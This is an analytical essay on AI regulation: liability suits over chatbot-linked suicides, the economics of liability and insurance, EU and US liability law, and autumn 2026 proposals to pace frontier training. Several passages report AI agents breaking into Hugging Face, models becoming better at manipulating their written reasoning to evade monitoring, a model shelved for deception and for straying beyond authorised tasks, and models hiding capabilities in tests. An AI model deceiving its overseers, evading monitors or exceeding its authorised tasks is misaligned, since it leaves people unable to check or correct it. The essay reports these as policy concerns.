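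The Raines sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They consider ChatGPT defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). They also argue that an alternative design was available, because OpenAI could already block users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). If that is true, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the precaution was technically impossible, though it could still argue that blocking such conversations would cut off people who need help.

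OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It says the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). Causation may be the hardest part of the case to prove. A jury would have to decide what would have happened if the chatbot had ended the conversations, and the chat logs can't show how each message affected Adam.

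In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that Raine be coordinated with 12 other cases against OpenAI (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August another judge, Ethan Schulman, approved lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, who are also suing Microsoft (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By December 1 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The cases are still pending.

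On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, and many of their claims resemble those Meta settled in August, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

The Raines could win even if the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product, because a negligence claim does not require a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, although courts still disagree about whether platforms are products, as SCOCAblog explains in *The platform is the product*.

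### Who should pay for a precaution

Economists judge liability less by whether it compensates the victims than by whether it leads companies to prevent harm when prevention is worth the cost. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. Its developer could halve that chance by spending $4 million a year. The company that deploys the model could achieve the same reduction only by spending $10 million. Either precaution would reduce the expected harm by

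$$(0.01 - 0.005) \times \$1{,}000 \text{ million} = \$5 \text{ million a year}.$$

The law should put the duty on the developer because the developer's precaution saves $1 million more than it costs, while the deployer's would cost twice what it saves.

It can matter whether the law holds the developer or the deployer liable. A liable deployer could in theory pay the developer to act, but a developer may have thousands of customers, none of whom wants to pay for a precaution that protects all the others.

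Negligence law can reach the same answer. In 1932, a US court held that a tugboat's owner had been careless not to fit a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to show that following common practice does not excuse a company if the practice was unreasonable. AI developers could not defend a missing safeguard just by showing that their competitors had left it out too.

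### Why liability fails for catastrophes

Now suppose that the developer could pay at most $300 million before going bankrupt. It would lose that amount whether the harm was $300 million or $1 billion, so its own expected saving from the precaution is only

$$(0.01 - 0.005) \times \$300 \text{ million} = \$1.5 \text{ million a year}.$$

A developer that cared only about money would not spend $4 million to save $1.5 million. The gap between the harm prevented and the developer's savings grows with the size of the disaster. If the disaster did $100 billion of harm, the precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, but the developer would still save only $1.5 million. The leading companies can pay far more than $300 million, but a pandemic could cost trillions.

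A rich developer may also do too little to prevent harm if victims struggle to prove what happened. If victims won only half the time, a developer able to pay the full $1 billion would save an average of $2.5 million by taking the precaution, and would still not take it.

One remedy is compulsory insurance. If the law required the developer to insure against the full $1 billion, a fair annual premium would be $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it. The precaution costs $4 million, so the developer would save money by taking it. Cover of $800 million would be just enough, because the saving on the premium would then equal the cost of the precaution.

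This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution and knows how much difference it makes. Insurers have data on millions of car crashes, but they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. They also cannot cover unlimited losses. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability for nuclear accidents to the insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues point out that this helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage itself. A cap can also weaken the incentive to be careful. In the example, a $300 million cap would have the same effect as the developer having only $300 million.

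The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts add punitive damages when a developer causes an accident that could have been much worse. US courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would use them to make developers pay for the risk of disasters too large for anyone to compensate.

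Suppose that the same weakness in the model also has a 10 percent chance each year of causing a $10 million accident, and that the precaution halves this chance too. Compensation for these accidents raises the developer's expected saving to only $2 million. The developer still escapes $700 million of the cost of a catastrophe. To make up for this, a court would have to add to each small accident

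$$\frac{0.01 \times \$700 \text{ million}}{0.10} = \$70 \text{ million}.$$

The precaution would then save the developer $5.5 million a year, and it would act.

Weil's proposal would make companies pay while they still can, and give them a reason to take near misses seriously. But if the catastrophe would cost $10 billion, the same calculation gives punitive damages of $970 million, which the developer could not pay either. That is 97 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive awards above a single-digit multiple will rarely be constitutional. A jury would also need to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened. And the catastrophe might be the first serious accident, in which case there would be no earlier lawsuit in which to award these damages.

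A rule set in advance avoids these problems by requiring the $4 million precaution. It works even if the developer has little money and victims could never prove the cause. But a regulator can misjudge the precaution. If it actually cost $8 million, the rule would waste $3 million a year, and a developer that found a better method for $2 million might not be allowed to use it. This is a good reason to prefer liability for ordinary harms. But when a harm is too large for any company to pay for, liability gives developers so little reason to act that some error in the rules is easier to accept.

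### The EU's new product liability rules

EU legislation will soon settle some of the questions that American courts are still deciding. The revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It imposes strict liability for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. A job applicant rejected by a biased recruitment tool could not claim compensation under the directive for the rejection alone.

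Software is a product under the directive, whether a company sells it on a disk or runs it in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. According to the directive's recitals, information is not a product, so European courts may also have to distinguish a chatbot's design from its words.

Suppose a company builds a medical chatbot on another developer's model, and the chatbot injures a patient because the model is defective. The company is liable as manufacturer of the chatbot. The model's developer can also be liable, as manufacturer of a defective component, if the company integrated the model or authorised its integration. The patient can recover the full amount from either. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the chatbot's design or from the company's instructions to the developer.

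Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available also becomes a manufacturer. Where product safety law does not define a substantial modification, a change qualifies if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen, and creates or increases a hazard. This test is more closely tied to danger than the AI Act's one-third rule, which is based on compute. Someone who removed a model's safeguards for a few dollars could therefore become a manufacturer. The modifier can escape liability by showing that the defect lay in a part the modification did not affect.

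Free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity is exempt. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company, not the original developer, is liable for the defects. The exemption protects volunteers and universities, but a business that downloads an exempt model takes on the risk of flaws it may be unable to find.

The most important defence for AI frees a manufacturer from liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. The test is based on the most advanced knowledge available, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance. The test also applies for as long as the product stays under the manufacturer's control, which can include the period when the manufacturer is able to update it. If researchers discover a dangerous flaw in a hosted model a year after its release, the developer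 can no longer use the defence if it leaves the flaw in place.

This seems a sensible compromise, but it protects least against abilities that surprise everyone, which are among the main reasons to worry about frontier models. Member states may limit the defence, so liability could vary between countries.

Victims also get help with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose relevant documents. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, as long as the claimant shows that this is likely. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have given similar help to people suing for negligence, including over some harms that the product directive leaves out. The European Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025, so those claimants must rely on national law.

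### American proposals

The United States has no equivalent directive, and state product liability laws differ. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. A deployer could also be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. States could still give people stronger protection.

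The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for states published in July 2026, goes further by making a frontier model itself a product and its developer the manufacturer, even when another company built the app. It also treats a model's harmful outputs as part of the product. A plaintiff like Garcia would no longer need to separate the app's design from its words, although a defendant could still raise the First Amendment.

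The developer would escape liability only if it proved that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count, nor would any change that the developer should have known its release would enable. It is well known that people remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so the developers of these models would answer for much of the resulting harm.

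Under the institute's bill, any developer, distributor or deployer that helped cause the harm could have to pay the whole amount, and could then recover shares from the others. A contract could not make a customer cover the developer's liability. To decide whether a model was defective, courts would consider how well people could control it, the developer's safety protocols and its tests before release. Developers would have to keep records for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. This duty may be the bill's most useful provision, because it would give victims access to evidence that only the developer has.

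The bill defines the models it covers less carefully. A "frontier" model only has to work in two areas of cognitive activity and be capable of causing death, severe psychological harm or similar damage without meaningful human control. Many ordinary chatbots could qualify. The definition of a developer mentions a figure of 10^26 operations, but it also includes anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" such a model, so the figure exempts nobody. A small company running its own chatbot could count as a frontier developer.

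A House Democrat released another draft in October 2026, on the same day as Senator Cantwell's safety framework. The draft would also make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Congress has passed neither this draft nor the AI LEAD Act. Both proposals work mainly through lawsuits after someone has been hurt, unlike the Senate's proposed duty of care.

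### Whether liability leaves more room to innovate

Under liability, a developer can switch to a better precaution without asking a regulator to rewrite a rule, and can release a new kind of product that no rule covers. Anthropic preferred this freedom to detailed early rules during the debate on SB 1047.

But a developer can use this freedom confidently only if it can predict how a court will rule. Garcia's case lasted about 15 months and ended without a decision on whether the app was defective. Another developer reading the order would learn that missing age checks might be a design defect, but not what kind of check would be good enough. A developer that underestimates the standard may face a ruinous verdict years later, while one that overestimates it may withdraw a useful product, such as a chatbot that could help some teenagers in distress.

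This uncertainty also affects companies unevenly. An established company with a lot to lose may become too cautious, while a start-up with almost no assets can ignore the same risk. Prescriptive rules would cost the start-up more relative to its size, but they would make it take precautions.

Kierans and colleagues argue that clear requirements can help innovation, and that rules on documenting and independently checking software have done so in aviation by making liability less uncertain. The analogy is imperfect because aircraft software changes far more slowly than AI models. But a developer that knows which tests and records a court will expect can plan for them, and its insurer can check for them.

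A law could give developers much of this certainty by treating compliance with a good safety rule as strong evidence of reasonable care, while letting victims show that the developer knew the rule was inadequate. The Future of Life Institute's bill provides only that compliance does not by itself protect a developer from liability. That is right for a weak or outdated rule, but developers would have more reason to follow good rules if the bill also specified how much compliance should count in their favour.

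## The proposals of autumn 2026 to limit the pace of training

Most of the rules described so far would slow developers down only as a side effect. A company that has to test a model and write a report releases it a little later, and lawmakers accept the delay. In autumn 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits meant to slow developers down, so that safety work can catch up with what models can do.

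Staff at the leading companies had raised the idea in July. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have signed, they warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

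In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

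Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. Models then were too weak to act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. The value of the proposals therefore depends partly on how much time they would gain.

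A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had expressed a similar view in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI checks its models' behaviour largely by reading their written reasoning. This check is becoming less reliable because newer models are better at manipulating their reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

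### Amodei's five principles

Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Lifland quotes and assesses most of them in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

| Principle | Stage it governs | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Start of training and of internal use | Assess alignment, monitoring and security risks each time, and publicly disclose serious incidents |
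| Testing and auditing | Trained models | Mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license |
| Embedded evaluators | All work inside the company, including training | Give outsiders roughly the access that employees have |
| Speed limit | Internal use for research | Wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successors |
| Pacing the frontier | Training and deployment | Hold back models that reach set capability levels until safety and security improve to match |

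The government could also block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". Officials would have to follow a defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This power is broader than the one in the FRONTIER Act, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. It is also much broader than the one in the bill Anthropic was circulating in October, which would have required the government to convince a court first.

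Blocking a training run is harder to justify than blocking a release, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Officials would have to rely on tests of earlier models and the company's own forecasts. Lifland expects any process to involve disputed judgement calls because risk assessment is still so poor, but would rather have the government make them than the companies. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials could enforce a cap without deciding how dangerous each model was, although they would still have to decide where to set it.

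Embedded evaluators may be the most useful of the five ideas. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would report every six months, whereas an embedded evaluator would be there when something went wrong. When OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May, an outsider with no deadline to meet might have recognised how serious it was. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the voluntary White House accord recommends similar steps.

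*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies that obey it to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The other proposals are divided on both questions.

The speed limit has no counterpart in the earlier laws or bills. Companies already use AI for routine parts of research, such as writing code to filter data. In the most extreme case, a model might design its successor, which would design the next, with no person understanding any of it. Amodei says AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it. The limit would draw a line somewhere between these two uses by making a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could make the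 wait much longer.

Two terms in this rule would be hard to apply. A company that improved its model a little every few weeks could argue that no single version was "significantly" more capable than the last. The rule also has to separate capabilities research from safety research, which Pachocki describes as closely intertwined. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began as a way to make models follow people's wishes, but it also made them far more useful.

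### What the companies did without a law

Anthropic announced several measures of its own on the same day. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company had postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the models' alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

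Anthropic also adopted a short version of the waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It can still use the model for other work, including safety research.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

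The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a release because of its own tests, even when a competitor is ready to take its customers. But the decision did not slow training, and a company can keep using a shelved model internally. OpenAI's leaders say they also paused training and evaluation of their top models in September, at "a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

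### How much time the measures gain

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project simulated the delay in its computer model of AI progress and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks.

The estimate is so low because it assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. Staff keep looking for better training methods, with help from existing models, so the run that starts in January should be better than one started in November. Lifland thinks the delay would be slightly longer than estimated.

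This is a good reason not to count on pretraining delays to slow AI down. Anthropic's delay may still have been useful, because the model estimates only when dangerous capabilities will arrive, not how well prepared the company will be for them. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the public is safer even if the next AI model arrives almost as soon as it would have without the delay.

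A waiting period gains more time, but it also costs a company less than its length suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would let a company do research 20 percent faster. During a 60-day wait, the company does 60 days' worth of research at the old speed instead of 72. Once the wait ends, it makes up the difference in

$$\frac{72 - 60}{1.2} = 10 \text{ days}.$$

If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would set the company back 30 days. The rule therefore restrains companies most when AI is speeding up its own development most, which is when Amodei wants a restraint. The company also loses time again with every new generation of models.

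Lifland gives median delays for two milestones: AI that can do all AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The estimate for the 60-day wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to an AI model. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during each wait with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back.

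The numbers in both analyses come from one model of a process nobody has observed, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The AI Futures Project also wants a full pause, which gives it some reason to find smaller measures inadequate. But the reasoning behind the numbers is sound. Even if the true delays were twice as long as estimated, a 60-day wait would gain about eight months, less than the year or two Amodei hoped for in September.

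### OpenAI's limits and perplexity

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman would limit how capable models become, rather than how soon companies can use them. Their *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on the same day as Amodei's essay, proposes that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a company would have to show that its safeguards work before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

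Altman and Brockman argue for delay on different grounds from Amodei. They write that something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", even if it is perfectly aligned. If they are right, solving alignment alone would not be enough to remove the limits.

Companies can agree on a limit only if they can measure it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The higher the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, the lower its perplexity and the better its predictions.

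Take a text of two tokens. If a model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, its perplexity is

$$\left(\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{8}\right)^{-1/2} = \sqrt{16} = 4.$$

The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called *loss*, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

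OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief reports that this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If the loss is in natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, so small changes in loss can accompany very large changes in ability.

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone. The limits would apply during pretraining, when a developer can measure loss as the run proceeds and stop before crossing one.

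Loss has an important advantage over the compute thresholds in existing laws because, unlike them, it reflects improvements in algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason, though not necessarily the right measure for pacing.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 and published the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

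The most serious problem is that loss measures only pretraining, and much of what recent models can do comes from the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
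| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Developers could also manipulate the measured loss by changing what they train on or how they format the test. Companies now want a low loss, but a limit would give them a reason to want a high one. A company could raise the figure without making its model less capable by testing it on unusual code that is hard to predict. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that each company uses its own data and units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. An independent evaluator could fix much of this by testing every company's pretrained models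 on the same secret text.

The third problem, which an evaluator could not fix, is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this might be more dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown how far a model may go to complete a task, and reinforcement learning rewards models for completing tasks. Anthropic also warned that companies could use the time to find better training methods (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Progress might then jump once the limit loosened.

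These are strong objections to using loss alone, but weaker ones to Pachocki's proposal, which included other measurements. Kaplan, too, wants to track several things: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are more closely related to the danger that worries both companies, but harder to measure. A model that can evade monitoring may also hide this ability in a test. Loss would be a reasonable early warning, and passing a loss limit could trigger closer examination, much as a compute threshold does now.

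### Regulatory capture and China

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026), a charge that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself and burden its competitors. As with SB 1047, Anthropic does have an interest here, because it already works with embedded evaluators and publishes risk reports.

The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. It applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would mostly restrain whoever was ahead, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. A rival that was still catching up could carry on. A proposal that serves a company's interests can still be good policy, and if Congress is worried about regulatory capture, it can write the rules itself, exempt small companies and have officials rather than developers choose the evaluators.

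Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, all competitors of Anthropic, publicly backed the September call, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spoken against slowing down two days earlier. A slowdown would make it less urgent to buy the chips Nvidia sells. Terry (2026) suggests in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November essay got a less warm reception outside Anthropic.

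Competition with China is a harder problem. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the United States could lose its lead without making the world safer. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes that the United States slow down by less than its lead, protect that lead with tighter controls on chip exports, and seek an agreement with China at the same time.

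Lifland agrees that the lead matters but thinks it is far too short. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. It would have the United States pause AI research now to show China that it is serious, then negotiate. If negotiations failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

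The disagreement is mostly about how long safety research needs. If a year or two is enough, the United States might be able to delay alone and keep its lead. If it takes ten years, export controls are unlikely to preserve that lead for long enough. Nobody has good evidence for either figure, so starting talks with China early is valuable on both views, because the talks would take time even if everyone wanted them to succeed.

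### Restraint by one company, or by all

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so its restraint has to be limited, as Anthropic's six weeks show. Constantin notes that the day before the announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Anthropic could hardly stop for a year while its competitors used AI to build better AI.

Amodei replies that good practices spread. When researchers join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in adopting it. This may work for hiring evaluators or publishing risk reports, which cost little. It is less likely to work for long delays, because a rival gains most by not copying them. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to influence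 others, which pushes everyone to go faster.

An agreement between companies would solve part of this problem, but Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The likely obstacle is competition law, because an agreement to delay products can harm customers whatever its purpose. A law that required the same delay from every company would avoid this obstacle.

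Outside verification would answer the objection that developers should not set their own limits. The Rupture Brief notes that Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside verifier or government overseer, and that each company would measure itself on its own private code. In September, Pachocki had wanted widely mandated safety standards, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. His version is better. Developers have to help design the measurements because they understand them best, but a company that judges whether it has met a milestone has a strong incentive to say that it has. Anthropic's January date has the same weakness, since Anthropic will judge its own progress.

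### The lawsuit to stop development

Some critics think that slowing down is not enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who should stop the car. In this analogy, Amodei's September proposal was like slowing from 90 km/h to 50, and the 14-day wait is more like slowing to 85.

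On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

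Garcia and the Raines sued over deaths that had already happened, whereas the nonprofits want to prevent a catastrophe. Suing beforehand avoids the problem that no company could pay for the damage afterwards, but it makes the case much harder to win. California generally lets private plaintiffs sue over unfair business practices only if they have lost money or property as a result. The judge would also have to decide which models are too advanced, without a statutory definition or staff to test them. An order against five American companies would not bind a developer in China.

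Even if the suit fails, it could lead executives to stop warning about these risks because they expect plaintiffs to quote them in court. That would be unwelcome because much of what the public knows about the risks comes from the companies.

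## Whether early rules slow technical progress: evidence from earlier regulation

Many opponents of SB 1047 predicted that it would hold back innovation, and critics make the same prediction about most proposals to regulate AI early. Laws on frontier models are too new to test this prediction well. Older rules on personal data, employment and medicines provide better evidence, though none of them is a close match for frontier AI.

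### How rules could hold back a fast-moving field

Some of the cost of obeying a law is the same for every company, because each one, whatever its size, has to read the law, write the documents and answer the regulator. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, warns that high compliance costs and vague safety standards favour established companies and could concentrate power over AI. If newcomers have many of the best ideas, everyone loses when they give up.

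Lawmakers who act early may also require the wrong thing. Frazier quotes Amodei's warning about "lines that seem important ex-ante but turn out to be silly in retrospect". One example is a proposal in Utah and Washington to make companion chatbots remind users, as often as every hour, that they are talking to an AI. Nobody knows whether the reminders work, and users may learn to ignore them. Once a law requires a method, companies must keep paying for it even after they find a better one.

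Delays could do the most damage, because developers use each generation of models to help build the next. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months, and a rule adds a month of review before it can build on each one. In 42 months the company would complete six generations, while a rival working at the same pace but not subject to the rule would complete seven.

Clear rules can reduce uncertainty, as Kierans and colleagues argued about aviation software, and a hospital may be more willing to buy a model that an independent expert has tested. Having no rules is also risky for the industry. A company can lose months of research after an accident, as OpenAI did after the break-in at Hugging Face, and the accident can lead to harsher laws than the industry would otherwise have faced.

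The fixed-cost argument is also weaker when a law covers only a few very large developers, as most frontier laws do. Frazier reports that start-ups dispute this, saying that revenue-based exemptions do not really spare them. They could be right if large companies pass their obligations on. Google, Apple and other platforms did something similar just before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, when they tightened their rules for the smaller companies that depended on them. A frontier developer could likewise demand more paperwork from every start-up that builds on its model.

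### Apps and start-ups after the GDPR

The GDPR took effect on May 25, 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, restricts what companies can do with it, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of global revenue. It applies to any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever the company is based.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third during 2018, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2 percent.

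The apps that left had few users, so their loss probably mattered little, but the drop in new apps is more worrying. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so the law seems to have prevented successful apps as well as failures. Higher costs would mostly have deterred failures if developers could predict which apps would succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps, not counting whatever they gain in privacy.

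A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google removed many of the apps itself. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. On one day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, 116,654 apps disappeared. The number of apps in Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, did not drop in the same way.

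This reply seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of all apps, but it weakens the finding about new apps less. Janßen and colleagues also had data on Apple's store, where the number of new apps also fell by about half. Google's clean-up cannot explain that drop, though something else might, such as an overcrowded market. The GDPR applied to any app with users in the EU, so the researchers could find few unaffected apps for comparison.

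They also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. So the law deterred some developers, but the survey cannot show how many, partly because it missed those who had already gone out of business.

Researchers studying investment had a better comparison group. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that deals in both places would have changed by the same percentage without the law. If deals grow by 10 percent in the United States and shrink by 10 percent in the EU, researchers using it attribute the whole gap to the law.

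An early version of a study of the GDPR's effect on investment in tech ventures used data up to September 2018. It found 17.6 percent fewer weekly deals in the EU, relative to the United States, and 39.6 percent less money in the average deal. The published version used data up to April 2019 and found 26.1 percent fewer monthly deals, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). Among ventures less than about three years old, the reduction was 30.3 percent. The effects were larger in the first six months than in the next six, suggesting that initial uncertainty caused some of the damage.

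The comparison may overstate how much investment disappeared, because an investor who moved a deal from Berlin to Boston would lower the European figure and raise the American one. American investors seem to have become warier of Europe, though. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the European industries most exposed to the law, financing rounds with American investors and no European ones saw a relative decline of 19.2 percent. Neither study measured inventions, though fewer deals may also mean fewer inventions.

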